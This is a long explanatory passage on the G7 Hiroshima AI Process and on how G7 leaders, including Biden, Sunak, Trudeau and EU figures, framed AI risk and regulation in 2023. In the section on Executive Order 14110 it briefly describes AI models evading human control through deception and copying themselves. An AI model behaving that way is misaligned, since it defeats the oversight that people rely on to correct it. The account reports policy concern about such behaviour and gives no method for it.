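# The G7 leaders who launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023

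## What the G7 leaders agreed on AI at Hiroshima

The Hiroshima AI Process is a set of international talks on generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images, sound or code. The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) ordered the talks on 20 May 2023, during their annual summit in Hiroshima, Japan. The name now also covers the results of the talks, including a voluntary Code of Conduct for AI developers.

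The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The presidency passes to a different member each year, and the country holding it hosts the summit and guides the agenda. Japan held it in 2023, after Germany and before Italy. The leaders' decisions are not legally binding. Their main product is a communiqué, a text they agree on and publish at the summit.

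Nine leaders met at Hiroshima, hosted by Japanese Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. The other national leaders were US President Joe Biden, French President Emmanuel Macron, German Chancellor Olaf Scholz, UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. The EU was represented by Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and Charles Michel, President of the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet.

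### How AI reached the agenda

OpenAI, an American company, released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, six months before the summit. By spring, artists and writers had accused AI companies of taking their work without permission, and Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT after privacy complaints. BusinessWorld (2023) reported that in April EU lawmakers called for a world summit on controlling such systems, and that Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, began an effort to write American rules. In the week of the Hiroshima summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US lawmakers that regulating AI was essential, according to Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023).

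The G7 began discussing principles for AI in 2016, during Japan's previous presidency. That discussion contributed to the 2019 AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that does research and sets standards for its mostly rich member countries. The principles are guidelines for trustworthy AI grounded in human rights and democratic values. In 2020 the G7 also backed the launch of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body for practical AI projects. The Hiroshima text mentions both the OECD and GPAI.

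Kishida took up generative AI early, meeting Altman in Tokyo on 10 April. Seiji Kihara, then a deputy chief cabinet secretary, sat in on the meeting. He wrote in his newsletter, *せいじ便り 94号*, that Kishida was the first G7 leader to meet Altman and wanted to hear from developers directly (Kihara, 2023). The government's spokesman said the two men discussed the merits of AI and its risks, including those to privacy and copyright (Arab News, 2023). On 19 April Kishida told executives of regional newspapers that the summit would take up ChatGPT. "International rules need to be created," he said.

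Kishida did not oppose the technology. At least six of his cabinet ministers had publicly promoted ChatGPT as a way to raise productivity, according to Sim (2023), in *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*. At an informal meeting on 9 May, Kishida heard an imitation of his own voice that the AI expert Takahiro Anno had made with a program that needed two hours of training. Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023) reported that Kishida also announced a council of experts on AI at the meeting and wondered aloud whether the government could keep up with the field.

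The new AI Strategy Council first met two days later, for forty minutes. Its members disagreed about how far to regulate. One wanted "soft law", meaning guidelines and standards, wherever possible. Another argued that well-designed binding rules can help business by making it more predictable, and that debating whether or not to regulate had become unproductive. Kishida closed the meeting by saying that other countries were looking for a balance between promoting AI and regulating it, and that Japan, as G7 chair, had to lead on common rules.

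It is less clear which risks he had in mind that day than the press coverage suggests. Sim linked his remarks to deepfakes (convincing AI fakes of real people) and leaks of private data. The official minutes, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), give his closing remarks in full paragraphs but include neither example. He spoke only of "potential and risks". A council member had raised deepfakes.

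On 15 May, four days before the summit opened, Kishida said publicly that he wanted to drive a "Hiroshima AI Process". The G7's digital ministers had already written much of what the leaders would agree on AI when they met in April.

### What the ministers had already settled at Takasaki

The G7 digital and technology ministers met on 29 and 30 April in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they said AI policies and regulations should be "risk-based and forward-looking". Risk-based regulation generally puts stricter requirements on uses of AI that could do more harm and leaves other uses fairly free. The ministers wanted such rules in order to keep an "open and enabling environment" for AI while reducing its risks. They also opposed the use of AI to undermine democratic values, suppress free expression or threaten human rights.

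The ministers' other main theme was interoperability, meaning that different countries' AI rules and tools should work together without being identical. For example, a company whose system had been audited in one country would not have to start over in another. In the action plan attached to the declaration as Annex 5 (G7, 2023), the ministers committed to helping companies and researchers take part in writing international technical standards, and to holding a workshop on tools such as risk assessments, audits and possible certification schemes. They wanted to work with the OECD, GPAI and the UN agency UNESCO on ways to measure trustworthiness. They also hoped to persuade developing countries to adopt the OECD AI Principles. The plan has no dates or budget.

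The ministers said they planned to convene further G7 discussions on generative AI and listed possible topics. Takeaki Matsumoto, one of the three Japanese ministers who chaired the meeting, told the AI Strategy Council in writing on 11 May that Japan would quickly set up a forum for these discussions and lead it. The leaders at Hiroshima therefore adopted a plan that was already under way, gave it a name and a working group, and ordered that it go ahead.

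### Paragraph 38

The leaders discussed AI on 19 May, during a working lunch of about 80 minutes that also covered trade and the world economy. Sunak had talked of "guardrails" for AI on his way to Japan, and von der Leyen spoke about AI rules at the lunch. The leaders issued their communiqué a day later. The full text, the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023), has 66 numbered paragraphs, and nearly everything on AI is in paragraph 38, under the heading "Digital".

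The leaders began with a qualified admission that the international governance of new digital technologies "has not necessarily kept pace" with technological change. They named AI, the metaverse and quantum technology as areas where governance should keep changing in line with democratic values, including fairness, accountability, transparency, safety, privacy and protection from online harassment. They also promised to work with technology companies to make safety and security a priority and to ensure that online platforms deal with the sexual exploitation of children.

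The next several sentences cover standards and interoperability. In the most important one, the leaders shared a "common vision and goal of trustworthy AI" but accepted that "approaches and policy instruments" for reaching it "may vary across G7 members", so it committed no member to changing its approach. Those approaches already differed widely. The EU was negotiating its AI Act, a binding law, and Canada also favoured binding rules, while Japan, the UK and the US relied mostly on guidance for particular sectors.

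The part on generative AI is short. The leaders saw a need to "immediately take stock" of its opportunities and challenges. They encouraged the OECD to consider analysing the effects of policy, and GPAI to run practical projects. Then they gave the order that created the process. The responsible ministers were to set up a working group of G7 members, run the process "in an inclusive manner" and involve both the OECD and GPAI. The talks "could include" five topics:

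- governance
- protection of intellectual property, including copyright
- transparency
- the response to foreign information manipulation, including disinformation
- responsible use of the technology

The word "could" meant that none of the five topics was compulsory. The leaders also did not say what the talks should produce, so a treaty, a report or a list of principles would all have satisfied the instruction.

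Later in the paragraph, the leaders returned to the metaverse and wrote that its governance, safety and human rights problems "should be addressed at the global level". They made no equally direct statement about the problems of generative AI.

### What changed between Takasaki and Hiroshima

Much of paragraph 38 repeats the ministers' wording from three weeks before, which makes the differences easy to see.

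| Subject | Ministers at Takasaki, 30 April | Leaders at Hiroshima, 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| How to write technical standards | "private sector-led multistakeholder processes" | "multi-stakeholder processes" |
| Standards and binding law | no such clause | standards work "respectful of legally binding frameworks" |
| When to take stock of generative AI | "in the near term" | "immediately" |
| Regulation | "risk-based and forward-looking" | neither term |
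| Disinformation as a topic | "disinformation, including foreign information manipulation" | "foreign information manipulation, including disinformation" |
| OECD AI Principles | reaffirmed as the basis for trustworthy AI | not named |

Removing "private sector-led" from the text on standards gives governments more room in the process, and the new clause on binding frameworks means that a voluntary standard should not conflict with a law. Both changes would have suited the EU, which was writing such a law, but neither text records who asked for them, so the EU's role is a guess.

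The change from "in the near term" to "immediately" adds urgency, at least on paper. The slight reordering on disinformation narrows the subject if read literally. The ministers had listed all disinformation, including foreign operations, while the leaders' version covers only foreign manipulation. It would leave out a fake video made within a country for that country's own election.

In paragraph 38, the leaders welcomed only the action plan on interoperability from the ministers' declaration, not the declaration as a whole. That plan, Annex 5, contains no commitment to risk-based regulation. The importance of the missing "risk-based" is easy to overstate, however, because the ministers' declaration still stood and a summit communiqué has to be brief on each subject.

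In paragraph 38, the leaders wrote of the "opportunities and challenges" of generative AI but did not use the word "risk". They used it freely on other subjects, writing of geopolitical risks, disaster risk and "de-risking" their economies. On AI, they did not mention loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop, or any other catastrophic harm, and neither had the ministers at Takasaki. Of the five suggested topics, only "governance" was broad enough to allow discussion of dangerous capabilities. The other four concern how people use generative AI, what it produces, who owns the material and how open its makers are about it.

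### AI's place in the summit

Outside paragraph 38, the communiqué mentions AI once, in a preamble bullet point where the G7 leaders say they are determined to "advance international discussions" on AI governance and interoperability. The leaders also wrote about keeping cutting-edge technologies from militaries that threaten peace, about export controls on microelectronics, about Russian disinformation, and about terrorists' use of emerging technologies, but they did not connect any of these with AI.

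AI was a small item at a summit about war and nuclear weapons. The leaders issued five separate statements at Hiroshima, on Ukraine, nuclear disarmament, economic security, clean energy and food, but none on AI (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *G7 Hiroshima Summit*, 2023). Kishida, the host, had spent six weeks preparing the subject and had named the process himself, but he did not mention AI in his opening statement at the closing press conference on 21 May (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Press Conference by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio*, 2023). That statement covered other results at length, from nuclear weapons and Ukraine to health funding, supply chains and North Korea.

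### Habuka's reading

Hiroki Habuka, a non-resident fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, analyzed the two texts closely in *The Path to Trustworthy AI*. He treated the ministers' declaration and the leaders' communiqué together as "the G7 statements", which hides the differences in the table above. For instance, he wrote that the G7 members agreed on risk-based regulation, but the leaders did not repeat their ministers' agreement on this.

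Habuka warned about the term "risk-based", which has different meanings in different frameworks. In the EU's AI Act, it means sorting AI systems into four classes, from unacceptable to minimal risk, according to their purpose and who uses them. In the voluntary framework of the US standards agency NIST, it means judging each system by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Habuka doubted that the shared meaning amounted to much more than the old rule that regulation should be necessary and proportionate. If he was right, the leaders gave up little by leaving the term out.

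Two of Habuka's other points do not match the communiqué. He listed online harassment and threats to children among the risks of AI that the leaders had identified. In paragraph 38, protection from harassment is one of the values that should guide the whole digital economy, and the sentence on children is about online platforms. The leaders did not present either as a danger of AI in particular. He also quoted them as declaring that "the common vision and goal of trustworthy AI may vary" among members, but the quotation leaves out the start of the sentence. In the full sentence, the approaches and instruments may vary, while the members share the vision. Habuka's conclusion that the G7 was not trying to make its members' policies uniform is still correct.

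His CSIS commentary holds up well on the larger question. He found the G7 more worried about harmful content than about problems inherent in AI, such as systems whose behaviour nobody can predict or explain, and the list of five topics supports that reading. He was also right that it was unclear in May 2023 what the members would do together beyond their existing national policies and their support for international bodies.

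### The deadline

The leaders instructed ministers to establish the process "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year". This could mean that the process had to exist by then, or that the discussions had to take place by then.

Japan's own accounts differ on what ministers had to do by the end of 2023. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023) contains both a summary of the 19 May session and a provisional Japanese translation of the communiqué. In the translation, ministers must create the process within the year. In the summary, they have the far more demanding task of starting discussions promptly and reporting their results within the year. Press accounts also differed. Gulf Today reported that the leaders would launch discussions in 2023, while Inquirer Technology's *G7 Leaders Call For AI Regulations* (2023) reported that ministers would deliver results by December.

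Japan worked to the demanding version. On 9 October, at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference held in Kyoto that year, Kishida said that he had proposed the process and that the leaders had told their ministers to deliver results within the year. His account is firmer than the sentence the nine leaders had published, but it matches the session summary, so he was not inventing it afterwards.

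Kishida was also more specific about risk than in May. In his Kyoto speech, he named "sophisticated fake images and disinformation that cause social disruption" and suggested technology that lets people check who originated a piece of information (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Internet Governance Forum 2023*, 2023). He again used disinformation as his example when he spoke of the "dark side of AI" in 2024. In Kyoto he contrasted the risks with benefits such as new drugs, better medical treatment and more efficient work, and promised public money for AI development in Japan. He said the ministers were preparing principles for everyone involved with AI, to be ready by the end of the year. He considered principles and a code of conduct for the developers of advanced systems more urgent, and wanted those ready for an online meeting of the leaders that autumn.

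## What Biden, Sunak and Trudeau said about AI risk in 2023

In October 2023, Sunak said in London that humanity could lose control of AI completely. Four days later, Biden ordered American companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. Trudeau left the subject mostly to a minister, but his government was the only one of the three with its own AI bill before parliament.

### Biden before and at the summit

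On 4 April, at a meeting with his science advisers, a reporter asked Biden whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," he said. "It could be." The official transcript, Biden's *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers* (2023), also contains his opening remarks, in which he named possible risks to society, the economy and national security, as well as bias and disinformation. He thought social media had shown what a powerful technology without safeguards could do to young people's mental health. He said companies should make sure their products were safe before releasing them, and he asked Congress for a law on privacy and advertising to children.

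A month later, on 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Biden dropped by and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger" and that he hoped they could "educate us", according to AP, which relied partly on a video from his Twitter account. The White House (2023) readout, published the same day, has a longer list of risks: to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Staff wrote the readout, which attributes the concern to both Biden and Harris.

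Biden did not mention AI at his closing press conference in Hiroshima on 21 May. The White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), covers 39 minutes, mostly on the US debt limit, Ukraine and China. The only account of what he told the other leaders about AI comes from his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, who spoke to reporters on 20 May. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Sullivan said that Biden had described the 4 May meeting and the government's work with the companies on a framework for managing risks, but he did not say which risks Biden had raised. Sullivan had left AI out of his opening summary and discussed it only when a reporter asked.

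### Did Sullivan put AI on the agenda?

Gizmodo Australia reported that the G7 was discussing AI for the first time, and at Sullivan's request. The claim seems to come from a more careful report by the New York Times journalist David E. Sanger, *Ukraine and China will dominate G-7 summit, but a new threat lurks*. Sanger wrote that AI "was not on the early agenda" and that Sullivan "began calling counterparts to seek a common discussion". He gave no date for the calls.

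Sullivan may well have made them, but they cannot be the whole explanation. Kishida had already promised the discussion in April, and the digital ministers had prepared for it, as The Japan Times (2023) noted before the summit. On the flight to Japan, Sullivan called AI a "substantial topic of conversation" without taking credit for it, according to the White House's *Press Gaggle by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *G7 summit calls for international AI standards* reports only that White House officials "hoped" the subject would come up. Most likely, Washington pressed for a discussion that Japan was already planning. "For the first time" is wrong, because the G7 leaders had adopted a common vision for AI in 2018, at a summit Trudeau hosted in Charlevoix, Quebec.

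### The voluntary commitments

In San Francisco on 20 June, Biden repeated the list of risks he had given in April, then told a group of experts that he had "a lot to learn" (*Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

On 21 July Biden announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their systems before release, share information about risks and invest in cybersecurity, according to the privacy group EPIC's summary, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). They also promised to develop ways of labelling AI-generated content. Biden spoke of the companies' "obligation" and "duty", but the commitments included no penalty for companies that broke them. He said that managing the risk would also require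 "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered largely the same issues, but Congress has not passed such a law.

In his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2023) on 19 September, Biden said that AI held "enormous potential and enormous peril", almost the same phrase he had used with the executives in May. He wanted to make sure that people governed the technology rather than being governed by it, and he offered to work on this with America's competitors as well as its friends. He also used the words "existential threat", but about climate change.

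### The executive order of 30 October

Biden's main action on AI in 2023 was Executive Order 14110, a presidential instruction to federal agencies that needed no vote in Congress. At the signing, he said he would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used". He invoked the Defense Production Act to do this, a law that gives presidents powers over industry in emergencies.

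The order does less than that. The text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. A company had to report:

- its training of such models, current or planned, and how it protected that work from attack
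- who held the model weights, the numbers that determine what a trained model does, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm

That section did not allow the government to stop a release. A company with alarming test results had to report them but could then go ahead with the release.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>, because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if, among other conditions, the machines could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would reach the general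 threshold in about twelve days. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used only about a fifth of the general threshold to train GPT-4, its strongest model at the time, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models.

The order also went further than Biden's speeches on the risk of losing control of AI. Its definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", and it required companies to report tests of whether a model could copy itself and spread. Biden mentioned neither when he signed it. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he spoke of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, hackers, biased decisions on housing and jobs, and social media that keeps teenagers on their phones. His most vivid example was voice cloning. He said three seconds of recorded speech were enough for a convincing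 imitation, and that on hearing one of himself he had wondered, "When the hell did I say that?" He again asked Congress to act.

### What replaced the order

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent, quarterly version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when Biden left office. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back as president. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. The opening statement of purpose criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

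Trump then issued orders to reduce AI regulation and counter state AI laws, as the law firm WilmerHale described in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). In June 2026 he returned to one of Biden's concerns with Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, chiefly so that agencies can examine what the models could do in a cyberattack. The text in the Federal Register rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance.

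Biden's compulsory scheme gave officials paperwork, while Trump's voluntary one gives them the model itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. There is dispute over how voluntary the new scheme is. One commentary, *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, calls it effectively a licensing scheme, since no leading developer could sensibly refuse. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. This gives other developers a reason to cooperate.

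### Sunak's change of tone

Sunak's government took a deliberately light approach in early 2023. Its white paper of 29 March, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. It proposed no new regulator and no immediate legislation.

Seven weeks later, on his way to Hiroshima, Sunak told reporters that companies must develop AI "safely and securely and with guardrails in place", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023). *Rishi Sunak says guardrails needed to keep AI safe*, in The National, called this a "hardening in tone". But Sunak added that guardrails had "been our regulatory approach" all along. His spokesman said that no country could solve the problem of AI by acting alone.

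The larger change came on 24 May, when Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Four days earlier, Sunak and the other G7 leaders had issued a communiqué that did not mention catastrophic harm from AI. It is unclear from the joint statement how likely Sunak thought such harm was, or whether he or the executives raised it. The statement also defends the white paper. The only concrete measure in the statement is the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team with £100 million to work on AI capability and safety.

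On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The first signatories, more than 350 researchers and executives, included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. The statement gives no probability of extinction and proposes no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. Critics, many of them researchers on bias and surveillance, replied that it drew attention away from harm AI was already causing. Sunak told reporters that the statement would worry people and that he wanted them to know his government was looking at the question very carefully.

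On 7 June, while Sunak was visiting Washington, his government announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. Five days later he told a technology conference in London that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of AI safety regulation, and that the three companies would give his government early or priority access to their models for safety research. He did not go to the UN General Assembly in September, and his deputy, Oliver Dowden, gave the British speech and spent much of it on AI. The collection *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI* places Britain among the countries that called for serious global action.

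Sunak gave his fullest account of the risks on 26 October, at the Royal Society in London. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the most unlikely but extreme cases, he said, humanity could completely lose control of a superintelligent system. He quoted the extinction statement, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this now and that some experts thought it would never happen.

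### Bletchley Park and the decision not to legislate

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Biden sent Harris and Trudeau sent his innovation minister, while Meloni and von der Leyen attended in person. On the first day, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, adopted the Bletchley Declaration. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. The declaration is not binding, but its warning was far stronger than anything the G7 leaders had written in May. The participants also commissioned a scientific report on the risks, chaired by Bengio.

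On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies backed government testing of new models before and after release. Sunak's main means of doing this was the AI Safety Institute, which he had announced in his October speech and built out of the taskforce. It gave the state its own experts to examine models, because he thought companies should not be "marking their own homework".

Yet in the same speech he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He thought early rules would discourage innovation, and he doubted that parliament could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". He therefore wanted government to learn to test the models before deciding on laws. This position is coherent for someone who regards the risk as grave but distant, but it depends on government having enough time to learn and on the companies cooperating in the meantime.

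In August, Parliament's science and technology committee had urged the government to bring in a narrowly focused AI bill that autumn, warning that American and European rules might otherwise become the standard before Britain had any. Sunak left such a bill out of his legislative programme, which the King read out on 7 November. In an open letter just before the summit, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and academics called the event a missed opportunity. They said it was dominated by large technology companies and by speculation about remote disasters, with little room for workers already losing out to algorithms.

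Sunak's argument works well against detailed technical rules, which might be out of date within a year, but less well against a simple legal duty to hand over models for testing, because parliament would not need to know what the tests would find. Biden had just imposed a duty to report with the same incomplete knowledge. The weakness soon showed when Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had yet to give the institute access to their models before release. Access improved later that year, when the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their launch.

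By February 2024 Sunak's ministers had accepted in writing that every country would eventually need AI legislation, once it understood the risks better. Sunak lost the general election that July. The new Labour government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, then repeatedly delayed its bill. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security, much as Washington was doing. The institute was still testing leading models in 2026.

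### Trudeau and Canada's AI bill

Trudeau said little in public about AI risk in 2023 and gave no major speech on it, though he had earlier hosted the Charlevoix summit and worked with Macron to create the Global Partnership on AI. The Canadian minister who spoke about AI that year was François-Philippe Champagne, who was responsible for innovation, science and industry.

Champagne had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. AIDA would have applied to "high-impact" AI systems in the private sector. A company responsible for one would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, monitor whether its measures worked, keep records and publish a plain description of the system. If the system caused serious harm, or was likely to, the company would have had to tell the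 minister, who could have ordered an audit or, if harm was imminent, ordered the company to stop using the system.

A company that broke these duties could have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The bill would also have created criminal offences, including one for knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious injury, with higher fines and up to five years in prison for individuals. As written, the bill was much tougher than anything Biden or Sunak proposed.

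But the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, which the government did not expect before 2025, so members of parliament could not tell which systems they were voting to regulate. The government had also written the bill without a public consultation. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected that the bill dealt with harm to individuals and largely missed harm to groups. She also pointed out that the official who would enforce it worked under the minister whose department was responsible for promoting the AI industry. Civil society groups asked the government to withdraw the AI part and start again.

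In April 2023, about 75 researchers and executives, including Bengio, urged parliament to pass the bill without delay and improve the details later. That autumn, Champagne tried to address criticism of the bill with amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for makers of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The changes were so extensive that the committee studying the bill effectively had to consider a new one.

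As a stopgap, Champagne launched a voluntary code for developers and managers of advanced generative AI on 27 September. Companies that signed promised to assess risks, test systems against attack, make AI-generated content detectable and keep humans overseeing their systems. Champagne said that Canada took the potential risks seriously, and that trust in AI would speed its adoption. BlackBerry, Telus and the AI developer Cohere were among the first to sign. Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, refused, writing that Canada needed more builders and no more "referees". Other critics said that a code without inspections or penalties would change little.

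Trudeau became more visibly involved in April 2024, when he announced C$2.4 billion for AI. Most of it was for computing power, and C$50 million was for a Canadian AI safety institute, which opened that November. By then C-27 was stuck in committee. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended parliament. This ended the session, so every government bill that had not passed lapsed, including AIDA. His successor, Mark Carney, appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025 Solomon said that he would not bring the old bill back as it stood, and that Canada should be careful not to overemphasize regulation.

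## Macron, Scholz, Meloni, von der Leyen and Michel on AI rules

Five of the nine leaders at Hiroshima represented the EU or one of its member states. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, after its institutions had negotiated the text throughout 2023. When these leaders spoke about AI rules that year, they were usually also defending the draft law or trying to change it.

### The AI Act at the time of the summit

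The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 to regulate AI according to its use. The proposal would leave most uses alone, put duties on high-risk ones such as hiring and policing, and ban a few. As an example of a use to ban, the European Commission (2023) gave social scoring, in which a state classifies and monitors its citizens with data captured without their knowledge. Written a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, the proposal had no rules for foundation models, the large models that companies can adapt to many uses.

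An EU law needs the agreement of the elected European Parliament and of the Council, where ministers from the member states vote. The Council settled its position in December 2022. On 11 May 2023, eight days before the Hiroshima summit, two committees of the Parliament backed a version with new duties for developers of foundation models, who would have to assess and reduce foreseeable risks and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training. The full Parliament adopted this version on 14 June, and negotiations with the Council began.

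The five leaders had different powers over the EU's AI Act. Von der Leyen headed the European Commission, which had proposed it. Macron, Scholz and Meloni led governments with votes in the Council, where four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy together have about 47%, so they needed only one more government to block the Act. Michel chaired the meetings of national leaders and had no vote on the Act.

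The communiqué's promise to respect "legally binding frameworks" left the Europeans free to carry on.

### Von der Leyen

On 15 May, the day Kishida announced his "Hiroshima AI Process", von der Leyen told reporters in Brussels what she expected from the summit. The *Statement by President von der Leyen at the joint press conference* covers Ukraine, China, economic security, clean technology and infrastructure, but not AI.

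Four days later she raised it in the opening session. The Commission's *Quotes from President von der Leyen at the first session* (2023) has three sentences on AI, after a much longer passage on clean energy. She said the potential benefits were great, "we need to agree to guardrails to develop AI in the EU", and AI systems should be safe, accurate, reliable and non-discriminatory "regardless of their origin". That last phrase fits the AI Act, which applies to any company that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

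Clark (2023) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence 'guard rails' needed, EU and UK leaders agree* that von der Leyen was echoing Sunak's phrase. Unlike him, she had a law in mind.

By September von der Leyen was talking about much larger dangers. At the G20 summit in New Delhi on 10 September, she called for a global framework on AI and said that even the technology's makers wanted politicians to regulate it, according to the *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023). Three days later, in the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, she told the European Parliament not to underestimate "the very real threats" and read out the experts' statement on the risk of extinction. She said AI was moving faster than its own developers had expected, which left a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it.

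Von der Leyen's plan had three parts, which she called guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. The guardrails were the AI Act, which she wanted adopted as soon as possible. To guide innovation, she offered AI start-ups time on Europe's public supercomputers and said the Commission would work with companies to have them follow the Act's principles before it took effect.

Von der Leyen's new proposal on governance was a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Scientists, technology companies and independent experts would study the risks and benefits of AI so that governments could respond quickly and together, building on the Hiroshima Process and other work. The UN General Assembly set up a broadly similar scientific panel in August 2025.

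The AI Act, which von der Leyen offered as a remedy, did not quite match her warning about extinction. The Commission had designed it around particular uses of AI, and the 2021 proposal did nothing about that risk. The Parliament's addition on foundation models came closest to addressing it, but Macron, Scholz and Meloni were about to resist that addition.

At Bletchley Park on 2 November, von der Leyen was more tentative about the technology itself. "I do not know how close we are to machines that can reason," she said, according to the prepared text, *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* (2023). She still wanted governments to act fast, and asked for an international alert system, reporting of serious incidents, and safety tests that all countries would accept.

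### Michel and Meloni

Michel left little on record about AI at Hiroshima. The Reuters report of his opening-day remarks, carried by Our Today as *EU's Michel calls for 'stable and constructive' cooperation with China* (2023), is about China.

In one sentence of a long speech to the UN General Assembly on 21 September, Michel compared generative AI, "particularly in the military sphere", to the nuclear arms race and said it was becoming an arena for geopolitical competition. The AI Act could not have helped with this, because it excludes military systems. Agence Europe reported the speech because of his plan for a summit of regional organisations.

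Meloni had spoken at the UN the day before and said far more about AI. Italy's independent data protection authority, not her government, had temporarily banned ChatGPT that spring, which gave the country a reputation for severity. Meloni worried mainly about work. She argued that machines had once replaced physical labour and freed people for intellectual tasks, but now "the human intellect risks being replaced", which could devastate the job market. She feared a world in which more and more people were unnecessary and a few held the wealth and power.

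Meloni did not want AI to become a "free zone without rules", and called for global governance to keep it within ethical limits. The transcript in *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI* shows that she also wanted to apply "algorethics", or ethics for algorithms, a term associated with the Franciscan theologian Paolo Benanti. She said Italy would put these themes at the centre of its G7 presidency in 2024. At Bletchley Park in November, she returned to the subject of jobs and announced that Italy's presidency would include a conference in Rome on AI and employment.

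The AI Act does little about this either. It regulates software that sorts job applicants, for example, but does not prohibit a company from replacing its whole staff with AI.

### Macron and Scholz before the joint paper

Macron talked about AI in 2023 mostly as an industry that France could lose. He visited VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, on 14 June, the day the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act. He announced €500 million for AI and wanted to "invest like crazy", according to *France President Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023). Asked whether the Act was too rigid, he answered that "the priority is to accelerate", quoted in Kramer Levin's *France's Take on Artificial Intelligence and on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

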